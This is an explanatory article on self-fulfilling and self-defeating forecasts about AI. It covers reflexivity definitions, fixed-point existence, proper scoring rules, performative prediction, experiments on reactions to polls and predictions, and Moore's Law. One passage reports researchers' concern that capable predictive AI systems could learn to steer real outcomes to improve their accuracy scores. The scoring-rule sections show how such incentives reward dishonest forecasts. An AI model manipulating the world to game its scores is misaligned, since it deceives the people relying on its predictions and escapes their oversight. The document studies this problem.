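# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating AI forecasts

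## How a forecast can cause, prevent or merely foresee an outcome

A forecast is reflexive if its publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publication makes it less likely. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) could plausibly be either, because their readers include people whose decisions affect how fast the technology develops, such as heads of AI laboratories, investors, officials and workers choosing a career. Developers also train AI models on large amounts of published text, which includes these forecasts. When a forecast about AI comes true, it is often hard to tell whether the forecaster only foresaw the event or helped cause it.

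Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the classic self-defeating case from the philosopher Roger Buck, who described it in 1963. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear of the forecast, believe it and turn their land over to other uses. So many of them do this that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. The economist may have been right about everything except the effect of speaking. (Whether he could have published some other figure, one that stayed right after the growers had responded to it, is a separate, mathematical question.)

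The opposite case is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the essay that named the phenomenon, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that was rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believed the rumour queued to withdraw their savings, the queue frightened other depositors, and the bank failed within two days. The prediction was false at first and became true because depositors acted on it. Merton noted that the prophet can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

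Merton invented his bank, though, and real banks seem mostly not to have failed this way. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) reviewed statistical studies of American banks from the years before federal deposit insurance. Runs did hit sound banks and forced some to suspend withdrawals temporarily. But the banks that failed outright in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932 where Merton set his story, had already differed from the survivors before the panic, so much of the time depositors' fear reflected an existing weakness. Solvent banks could survive a run because their large depositors, who knew more about the bank's finances, kept confidence in them.

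### Foreknowledge and causation

Theologians have long argued over a version of this problem. Strong theological determinism is the view that God causes every event. In the words of the philosopher Derk Pereboom, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism*, God is "the sufficient active cause of everything in creation". Weak theological determinism is the view that God foreknows every event, so the future can go only one way, whether or not God brings it about.

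Foreseeing an event is different from causing it. Suppose a machine could detect tomorrow's events and display them in a locked room that nobody enters. The display would depend on what people were going to do but would not affect their actions.

An old argument holds that foreknowledge takes away freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) presents it roughly as follows. Suppose some being infallibly believed, in the past, that a person would do a certain thing. The person cannot now undo that belief, because nobody controls the past, and cannot make it mistaken, because the being is infallible. So the person does the thing by necessity. Philosophers still dispute the argument, but even if it works, it concludes only that the act is unavoidable, not that the belief causes it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adds that the argument applies to any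 being with infallible foreknowledge, not just God.

The distinction applies fairly naturally to AI. Suppose a well-known researcher predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, will arrive by 2030, and it does. On the strong reading, the forecast helped to produce AGI, perhaps because investors believed it and funded data centres they would not otherwise have funded. On the weak reading, the researcher foresaw AGI's arrival, and it would have come by 2030 even without the forecast.

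But the analogy is imperfect. Pereboom's God is a sufficient cause, whereas a published forecast is at most a partial one, alongside chips, engineers, electricity and luck. Both readings can also be partly true of the same forecast, since a researcher might read a trend correctly and then speed it up by talking about it. Neither reading makes the outcome inevitable. Human forecasters are fallible, so the argument from infallible foreknowledge does not apply to them, and a forecast that moves a great deal of money can still fail because the methods stop working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism have no logical connection for people and other finite agents, and parts of a world could be highly predictable without that world being deterministic. Neither kind of theological determinism allows a case like that of Buck's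 growers, because an infallible being cannot foresee a glut that then fails to come.

### What makes a forecast reflexive

The probability definition comes from *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011). Earlier philosophers had asked whether publishing a prediction changed it from false to true or from true to false. Kopec thought this too strict, because chance plays some part in nearly everything social scientists predict. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten others will each toss a coin to decide. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall his way, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Smith can win only if all ten coins fall her way. The broadcast has raised Jones's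 chances from about 0.1 percent to about 99.9 percent, but the older definition would not count the prediction as self-fulfilling because Jones could still lose.

Let E be the predicted event and D the publication of the forecast. The forecast is reflexive when P(E | D) differs from P(E | not-D). It is self-fulfilling when the first probability is higher and self-defeating when it is lower, though Kopec calls the latter "self-frustrating". The comparison must be between the same world with and without the forecast. Forecasters may well publish bolder AGI dates when progress is already fast, in which case bold forecasts would precede rapid progress even if nobody read them.

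Kopec calls a prediction "strongly reflexive" if publishing it is enough to switch it between true and false, and "weakly reflexive" if publishing it changes its probability. These terms are unrelated to strong and weak determinism. Kopec distinguishes predictions by the size of their effect, and even weakly reflexive ones have some effect, whereas weak determinism is the model for a forecast that has none.

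The probability test gives odd results when a prediction is very exact. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which a strong version of economic theory predicted that people would contribute nothing to a shared fund. Most groups contributed 40 to 60 percent of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20 percent. Lowe imagines a version in which hearing the prediction caused that gap. (In reality, selfish people may be more likely to study economics.) A total of exactly zero is almost impossible whether or not people hear the prediction, so on Kopec's test the prediction is barely self-fulfilling, even though those who heard it moved more than halfway towards it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, called timelines, have the same problem. A forecast of AGI in 2027 might bring AGI forward from 2040 to 2033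 and still be wrong. It seems better to apply the test to a range, such as "AGI before 2035", than to a single year.

Harel raises a different objection, that definitions of this family depend only on whether circulating the prediction made a difference and not on how. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear in some period. If the prediction were not circulated, it would be too high. But editors decide that the prediction is a hot topic, and their stories about it bring the total up to the predicted number. No editor believes the prediction or even needs to understand it. Harel does not consider this the phenomenon worth studying, which requires agents to change their behaviour because they believe the *content* of a prediction.

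A famous AGI forecast could draw students into the field just by getting people to talk about AI, and the same students might have come if the forecast had said 2060 instead of 2030. Under Kopec's test, their arrival would correctly count as an effect of the forecast, but that wouldn't show that they had believed the date.

Harel also wants to avoid counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened without the forecast, because nobody can observe them. He instead compares a theory's predictions in one period with its predictions of the same quantity in a later period, after agents have begun to react. This method suits wheat prices, which recur every year. AGI will arrive at most once, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and judging a forecast's effect on it still requires a counterfactual, even though that is speculative.

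### From publication to outcome

Showing that a forecast caused or prevented an outcome therefore means showing that decision-makers read it, that they believed it, that it changed a decision, and that the decision changed the outcome. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a similar process in which someone treats a prediction as credible, someone uses it, the system it describes is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome follows. In the wheat case, their first three steps occur, but the outcome is the opposite of the one predicted.

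The second link, belief, requires only that someone take the forecast seriously enough to act on it. King and Mertens list reasons for relying on a prediction that have little to do with evidence, including the forecaster's reputation, wishful thinking, and the fact that other people already rely on it. Biggs points out that wrongly acting on a prediction and wrongly ignoring it can do unequal harm. A depositor who half-doubts the rumour should still withdraw, because a needless trip to the bank is a small inconvenience, while waiting could mean losing everything. By the same reasoning, an investor who gives AGI by 2030 only one chance in ten might still buy shares in an AI laboratory.

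A prediction can change how an outcome is measured without changing the outcome itself. King and Mertens give the example of software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols there and record more offences, even if the residents behave as before. AGI looks vulnerable to this because researchers disagree about its definition. People who have spent years expecting AGI by a certain date may use a looser definition of it when that date comes.

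The final link is the hardest to establish, because a forecast can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. King and Mertens compare this with a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started a similar one. They count such a forecast as self-fulfilling because it did cause the outcome. Kopec's test does not count it if the backup cause was certain to produce the outcome, because the forecast then did not change the outcome's probability. This test is more useful for judging whether AI forecasts matter. If a forecast persuades one company to build a system that a rival was about to build anyway, the forecast helped cause that system, but it may have changed only who built it.

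### Three explanations for a correct forecast

An accurate forecast may have moved others, but there are two rival explanations to rule out first.

A forecast may come true because the forecaster had read the same evidence as the people making the decisions. Biggs treats this as the ordinary case, in which belief follows reality, and distinguishes it from self-fulfilment by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed. Researchers have tested this in schools by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise, then testing all the pupils later. Under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, a real but modest effect that put 63 percent of them above the other group's median. In ordinary classrooms, Biggs reports, teachers' expectations usually agree with pupils' earlier results, so a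 good part of their apparent foresight is accurate observation. Researchers cannot randomly assign AGI forecasts to laboratories, so the next best evidence usually comes from dates and documents, which can show, for example, whether a company had committed itself before the forecast appeared.

Forecasters may also have been announcing their own plans. The head of a laboratory who predicts a new model by spring, and then releases one on time, need not have influenced anybody. The plan caused the release, and would have done so if the head had kept quiet. This looks like strong determinism, because the event follows from the speaker's will, but *publishing* the forecast had no effect. The distinction is less clear when the announcement attracts money or staff that the plan depended on, because publishing it then helped to cause the release. It is also hard to separate foreseeing from causing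 when laboratory heads say they merely see a development coming. A God who foresees an event and could stop it is hard to tell apart from one who ordains it, and the same is true of a company that foresees the result of a project it could halt.

The remaining explanation is that the forecast changed what other people did. If so, its success is poor evidence that the forecaster understood the world. Kopec analyses this with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In his example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst who hypothesizes that A will vote for X predicts that X will win. If the analyst tells nobody, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false. The ratio is 3, so a win for X is decent evidence for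 the hypothesis. If the analyst announces the prediction and this persuades B to vote for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio drops to 2. With other reactions from the voters, the ratio can rise to 4 or fall to 3/4, where the analyst's success counts slightly against the hypothesis. When publication guarantees the event, the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence either way.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe AGI forecasts as "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". They say optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting funding and talent and signalling regulatory urgency, while pessimistic forecasts may slow it by reducing investment or encouraging complacency. They do not regard this influence as bad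 in itself, because a shared forecast can help firms coordinate. Their example is Moore's Law, the prediction of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which the semiconductor industry came to use as a schedule. Moore's Law is not an AGI forecast, however, and for AGI they describe a plausible mechanism but do not measure it.

It is also strange to list regulatory urgency among the accelerants, because officials who think AGI is close might just as easily restrict it as subsidise it. Sarma and colleagues do acknowledge that forecasts can provoke regulation with unintended effects. A single prediction of early AGI could persuade investors to build faster and governments to restrict development. The investors would help fulfil the prediction, like Merton's depositors, while the governments would help defeat it, like Buck's growers. The outcome would depend on which response was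 larger.

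## Whether a forecast can stay accurate once people react to it

Buck's economist predicted a low price for wheat, and growers made the forecast wrong by planting less. He might have been right if he had published a different price. In an invented example, a forecast of $4 a bushel leads growers to plant so little that the price rises to $6, while a forecast of $6 leads them to plant so much that it falls to $4. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in planting, some forecast in between, perhaps $5, would lead them to plant just enough wheat for it to come true.

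*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be accurate.

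Their proofs rely on a reaction function, which gives the actual outcome for each forecast someone might publish. A forecast that stays correct after people react to it is a fixed point of that function. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could predict the outcome correctly in private, that the predicted quantity had a finite minimum and maximum, and that the reaction function was continuous, meaning it had no jumps. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point.

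For a single probability, a graph shows why a forecast can stay accurate after people react to it. The horizontal axis is the published probability p, the vertical axis is the resulting real probability R(p), and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The curve R(p) must start on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and end on or below it at p = 1, because probabilities can't be below 0 or above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

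Simon applied the same reasoning to elections, where a poll might draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one behind. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction already arise when a forecast is kept private. That seems too optimistic, because their theorem proves that a correct public forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never find the correct figure.

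### A worked example

Let p be the published probability of AGI by 2030, and R(p) the real probability once laboratories, investors and governments have reacted to it. Suppose also that publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing p = 0. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose higher forecasts attract more investment, so that the real chance of AGI is R = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Without a forecast, the chance is 20 percent. Publishing a forecast of 80 percent raises it to 60 percent, so the forecast partly fulfils itself but is still 20 points too high. A forecast of 40 percent is accurate, because publishing it raises the real chance to 40 percent.

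Now suppose a high forecast mostly alarms governments, which restrict the largest projects, so that the real chance is R = 0.6 - 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Without a forecast the chance is 60 percent, and publishing 80 percent cuts it to 20 percent. But a forecast of 40 percent is again accurate, because publishing it makes the real chance 40 percent.

So a forecast of 40 percent is accurate in both worlds, although it doubled the chance of AGI in one and cut it by a third in the other. It would also be accurate if the chance were 40 percent whatever anyone published, as weak determinism describes. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a forecast caused an outcome, hindered it, or predicted it without affecting it. This is a serious problem for anyone judging AGI forecasters by their records.

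If the reaction has a threshold, there may be no accurate number to publish, even for a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react. Suppose a government ignores AGI until the published probability reaches 50 percent and then halts the biggest training runs, so that R = 0.8 when p is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. Any forecast below 50 percent is too low, because the real chance is then 80 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, because the real chance is then 20 percent.

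A threshold can also make more than one forecast correct. Suppose investors fund the necessary data centres only if they think AGI is at least 50 percent likely, so that R = 0.1 when p is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would then both be correct if published. The forecaster's choice between them determines how likely AGI is, and further study of chips or algorithms would not show which one to publish.

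Smooth reactions can have several fixed points too. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. The real probability depends continuously on the published one, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be correct. The 60 percent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper published 65 percent, the real probability would be about 66 percent, and if the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match, the forecast would rise to 90. Starting from 55 percent, it would fall to 10.

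Palacio-Vera explains where such cases come from by dividing people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a road they hope will be empty are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not, because the announcement determines what people expect of each other. Investors in AI could plausibly be either, since some will fund a laboratory only if they expect others to keep funding it, and some will avoid a market they expect to be crowded.

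### When no published forecast is correct

Critics of the 1954 results have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity, and Harel collects several of their arguments. Aubert objected that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only 11 values, so a continuous curve cannot describe it. Øfsti and Østerberg added that newspapers round their figures and readers round them further, so 42.8752 percent and 43 percent have the same effect. Henshel pointed to shops that charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, which puts a jump in the demand curve. He suggested that the theorem might not apply to anything.

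Some of these objections are stronger than others. The fact that votes come in whole numbers matters a lot with ten voters but very little with ten million, where the best available forecast would normally be off by a tiny fraction of a percent. It matters even less for a forecast like "a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2030", because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even though AGI either arrives or does not.

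Thresholds are a bigger problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps commonly arise when decision-makers act because a prediction has crossed a cut-off. Perdomo's example is a school whose counsellors give extra attention to pupils with predicted scores below a fixed line. If thousands of people have different cut-offs, their jumps will largely average out into a smooth curve. Jumps caused by a few governments and laboratories, each able to change the outcome alone, would not average out this way, so the theorem's assumption seems less likely to hold for forecasts about AGI than for forecasts about wheat.

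In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model in which people trade goods under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved. This problem does not depend on odd behaviour by consumers or voters. The result does not show that correct forecasts are rare, only that one cannot assume a correct forecast exists.

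Harel sorts self-defeating reactions by whether anyone can predict them and whether people are trying to make the forecast fail. He calls a reaction *weak* if it is predictable and people are simply pursuing their own goals, as Buck's growers were. (His labels are unrelated to Kopec's strong and weak reflexivity.) Whether a correct forecast exists in such a case depends on the shape of the reaction function.

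A reaction is *strong* if nobody could have predicted it, usually because it involves invention. In Harel's example, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who believes the announcement then invents one that can. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is never possible in such cases, because no one can write down a reaction function that includes an invention nobody has thought of.

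"Never" seems too strong, at least for probabilities. The physicist cannot say what the engineer will invent but might still estimate how often desperate engineers succeed. If announcing a 30 percent risk of impact would prompt an effort with a 70 percent chance of working, then the forecast is correct. Harel also concedes that creativity can upset forecasts that nobody has read. His point that a forecast can provoke an invention is more useful for AI. A prediction that a chip shortage will delay AGI until 2040 might lead somebody to find a method that needs fewer chips.

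A reaction is *vicious* if people set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, and they thought it unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, arguing that firms under a price cap might deliberately produce less than the government's economists predicted, so that the shortage discredits both the economists and the cap. He admits that such schemes are hard to verify, because firms would hide them.

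A machine with no motive can also make a prediction false. A box with a red light and a green light could be built to read a prediction of which light it will flash and then flash the other. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses such a box to examine a puzzle that philosophers have discussed since Karl Popper and Michael Scriven. Laplace held that in a deterministic world, an intelligence that knew every particle and every law could calculate the entire future. That intelligence should be able to predict which light the box will flash, but any prediction it shows the box will be false.

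A beginner could program such a box, even in a deterministic world. Ismael argues that determinism does not make a perfect predictor possible, at least not one inside the world it predicts. The laws fix the future only given the *total* state of the world. However many facts a predictor inside the world collects, it can never rule out interference from something it has not yet detected. According to relativity, some influences that will reach the box tomorrow cannot have reached the predictor today.

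The box is an extreme case of the government with a threshold. For green, R = 1 when the published probability is below 0.5 and R = 0 otherwise. The box can make a prediction wrong only if it reads the prediction. An observer who writes "green" on a slip of paper and hides it from the box can easily be right, just as the display in a locked room can be right about people who never enter.

Few people in AI would act like the box and make a forecast wrong just because someone made it. Campaigners against AGI would want to stop it just as much if forecasters had said it was impossible. A laboratory could hold back a system to spite a forecaster, but it would lose revenue and its rivals might release theirs anyway.

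### Why rewarding accuracy can mislead

Kopec suggested that studying reflexive forecasts stated as probabilities would require scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by publishing what they really believe, provided the forecast cannot affect the event.

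The expected Brier penalty is R(1 - p)² + (1 - R)p², which equals (p - R)² + R(1 - R). The term (p - R)² measures how wrong the forecast is. The term R(1 - R) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is perfect. If R is fixed, the forecaster can reduce the penalty only by being more accurate, but if R depends on p, the forecaster can also reduce it by making the event more predictable.

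With the self-fulfilling function R = 0.2 + 0.5p, the p² terms cancel and the expected penalty is 0.20 + 0.1p. A forecaster who publishes the correct 40 percent has an expected penalty of 0.24. Publishing zero lowers it to 0.20, even though the forecaster knows the real chance is then 20 percent. The dishonest forecast scores better because it makes AGI less likely, and an event with a 20 percent chance is easier to score well on than one with a 40 percent chance. The scoring rule, which was intended to reward honesty, therefore gives the forecaster a reason to discourage investment.

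| Invented reaction function R | Forecasts that stay correct | Forecast with the best expected score | Real probability after publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 - 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.3875 |
| 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are reaction functions with exactly one fixed point where some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. Under fairly mild conditions on how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with randomly chosen linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between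 the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, and errors of more than five to ten points were common. Real reactions need not be linear or random, so these figures show only that the problem isn't limited to contrived examples.

For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to the truth, provided there is a known limit on how sharply people react. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No such rule exists for three or more outcomes, which matters for timelines because "before 2030, in the 2030s, or later" already has three.

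*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a parallel theory in machine learning for models whose predictions change the data later used to judge them. It calls a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error once its own influence on the data is counted. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces. For a published probability scored by a strictly proper rule, a stable forecast is a fixed point. In the self-fulfilling example, 40 percent is stable and zero is optimal.

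A forecaster can try to reach a stable forecast by repeatedly correcting the last one. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the real chance R = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecaster who starts at zero sees that the real chance is 20 percent and publishes that, which raises the chance to 30. Further corrections give 35 and then approach 40. With R = 0.6 - 0.5p, the forecasts run 0, 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and approach 40 from alternating sides. With the government that acts at 50 percent, the forecasts alternate between 80 and 20 forever. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such procedures because the forecaster takes people's reactions as given at each step and so has no incentive to manipulate them. They also showed that a prediction market would settle close to a fixed point if each trader had only a small influence on the price.

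This is hard to apply to AGI because forecasters revise their timelines without ever observing the real probability that their last forecast produced. They see only investments, laws and new models, and must estimate the probability from those.

Later work has made stability look less attractive as a goal. *Performative Prediction* had identified conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed cases in which the only stable model has the highest expected error. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, for models with many parameters, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A forecaster giving a single probability could find a stable point by trial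 and error if the reaction function is known and continuous. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives reasons to prefer stability, including that it is easier to check.

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo proposes randomizing when no single forecast is correct. In the example of the government with a threshold, a forecaster could publish 50 percent half the time and just under 50 percent the other half. AGI would then arrive in half of all cases ((0.8 + 0.2) / 2), which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proved that forecasters can always find predictions that are right on average in this sense, even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast.

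But he also shows that such predictions can be useless. In his example, people's reactions push the real probability one point above any forecast of up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. Randomizing around 50 percent is right on average but explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its Brier penalty is about 0.25. Publishing 0 or 100 percent would be off by only one point and would reduce the penalty to 0.01. Being right on average over many repetitions also matters little for an event like AGI, which happens at most once.

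Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. Oesterheld and colleagues worry about this steering because they have in mind very capable AI systems that answer questions about the future and might learn to shape it to improve their scores. Each position makes sense for its own case. A school that predicts which pupils will fail wants to change the result. But a forecaster who picks an AGI date for its effect on investors has become an advocate, and readers who expect an estimate should know that.

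### A correct forecast as evidence

In Kopec's election with three coin-tossing voters, announcing that X would win lowered the likelihood ratio from 3 to 2, which made X's victory weaker evidence for the hypothesis that A would vote for X. The ratio can also change in other ways, because voters' reactions may depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the announcement leads A to toss first and tell the others the result. If A is voting for X, B and C toss their coins as before, and X wins with probability 3/4. If A is voting for Y, B and C both vote for X, who is certain to win. The ratio is now 3/4, so X's victory is slight evidence against the hypothesis that A would vote for X.

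If the reaction is reversed, B and C join A when A votes for X and toss their coins otherwise. X is then certain to win if the hypothesis is true and has a 1/4 chance of winning if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so X's victory is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than it would have been if the analyst had said nothing.

The same could happen with AGI. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI by 2030 on the theory that larger versions of existing models will be enough. If the forecast attracts money for every approach, AGI may arrive even if the theory is wrong, so its arrival is weaker support for the theory. If the money buys only larger models, it helps mainly when the theory is right, so AGI's arrival is stronger support. If disappointing results from larger models set off a rush into other methods, and those methods were more likely to succeed, AGI's arrival would count against the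 theory. We would therefore need to know what the money paid for to judge how much credit the forecaster deserves.

### How much people react to published figures

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react, and experiments have measured a few such reactions. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, new free trade agreements and public financing of elections. Later in the same survey, they showed each person a randomly chosen level of public support for each policy, between 20 and 80 percent, described it as an average of the best polls, and asked again how likely the person would be to vote for the policy.

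Raising the displayed support from 20 to 80 percent increased people's own support by about 8 points. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, on which many people had no firm view. It was 6.3 points for Afghanistan and 3.5 points for election financing, neither large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also showed some people the *probability* that a policy would pass. This had no effect on opinion, though the published article leaves out that comparison.

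An effect of 8 points for a change of 60 gives the reaction function a slope of about 0.14. A poll that overstated support by 20 points would therefore raise real support by less than 3, leaving most of the error in place. A later experiment, described on the European politics blog LSE EUROPP, found that people who saw a poll held much the same opinions as people who did not. It found weak evidence of a bandwagon effect among people who saw polls on vaccination and changed their minds about what others thought.

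An AGI timeline is more like the probability of passage than like the poll, so it is interesting that the probability had no effect. But the survey measured what people wanted, and learning that a law will probably pass gives them little reason to like it. Unlike the voters, investors have a reason to act on a probability, because they stand to make or lose money on whether AGI arrives.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people react when an AI predicts their choices. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always yields $1 more than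 taking only Box B. Yet in the first study, 41 percent of participants took only Box B, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined its contents.

No real AI made the predictions. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. The "AI" always predicted that some participants would take both boxes and that the rest would take only Box B. The accuracy of these fixed, arbitrary predictions rose from 50.7 percent to 59.2 percent.

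Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a sense it was, but the prediction worked largely because it determined what each choice paid, and belief may have had little to do with it. The whole improvement came from people who faced the constant prediction of "both boxes". For them Box B was always empty, so anyone who chose it alone earned nothing, and many learned to take both boxes for the sure dollar. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent.

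A forecast of AGI could work the same way. If a large investor believes it and pays high salaries for AI research, engineers will move into the field whether or not they have read the forecast. Anyone tracing the forecast's influence would have to examine the investor's beliefs rather than the engineers'.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can partly solve this problem by giving a separate forecast for each of several conditions. For example, a forecaster might replace a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2030 with a 60 percent chance if spending on AI keeps doubling and a 20 percent chance if it levels off (these figures are also invented). If readers respond by spending more, they change which condition applies but don't make either figure wrong. The forecaster also doesn't have to guess how people will react.

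The remedy works only as far as the conditions cover the ways people react. If the forecast also led governments to restrict large projects, the 60 percent estimate could be wrong even if spending doubled. Even an accurate forecast can influence what happens. If an investor reads that doubling the spending would triple the chance of AGI and decides to double it, the forecast would be correct and would also have helped to bring AGI about.

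Conditional forecasts also give experts an incentive to mislead when the forecasts guide decisions. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the better predicted chance of success. Policy A would succeed 60 percent of the time and policy B only 10 percent. If an expert reports these chances honestly, the government chooses A and the expert's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the expert falsely gives A a 5 percent chance and still reports 10 percent for B, the government chooses B and the expected penalty drops to 0.09. The lie goes undetected because the government never tries A.

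*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that this problem has no general solution for a decision-maker who relies on one expert and always takes the action that looks best. The decision-maker can avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried. This is tolerable for advertisements, but it is hard to imagine a government choosing national AI policy that way. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what another loses. A forecaster would then gain nothing by steering the government towards an easily predicted policy, because the policy would be easier for its rivals to predict too.

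A forecaster could also predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI systems built to answer questions took this approach, asking them about worlds that their answers could not affect. For AGI, such a forecast would provide the counterfactual needed to judge the effect of a published one. But it could be tested only if it stayed secret, because people could react to it once it was published.

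## Moore's Law as a forecast that became an industry schedule

Moore's Law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at a steady rate. It is easier to test than a forecast of AGI because new generations of chips arrive every few years, and anyone can compare their dates with the predicted ones.

### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore was head of research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that chips would make electronics cheap. Putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. So at any time, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every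 year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

That figure corresponds to a single transistor in 1959 doubled 16 times (2^16 = 65,536). Moore had drawn his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Yet *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) records that a memory chip introduced in 1975 did contain almost 65,000 components.

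The match is less impressive than it looks. Mollick (2006) points out in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's graph of progress up to 1975 has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore could find hardly any products from those years near the line. And the 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device, a type of memory that soon failed commercially because background radiation disturbed it.

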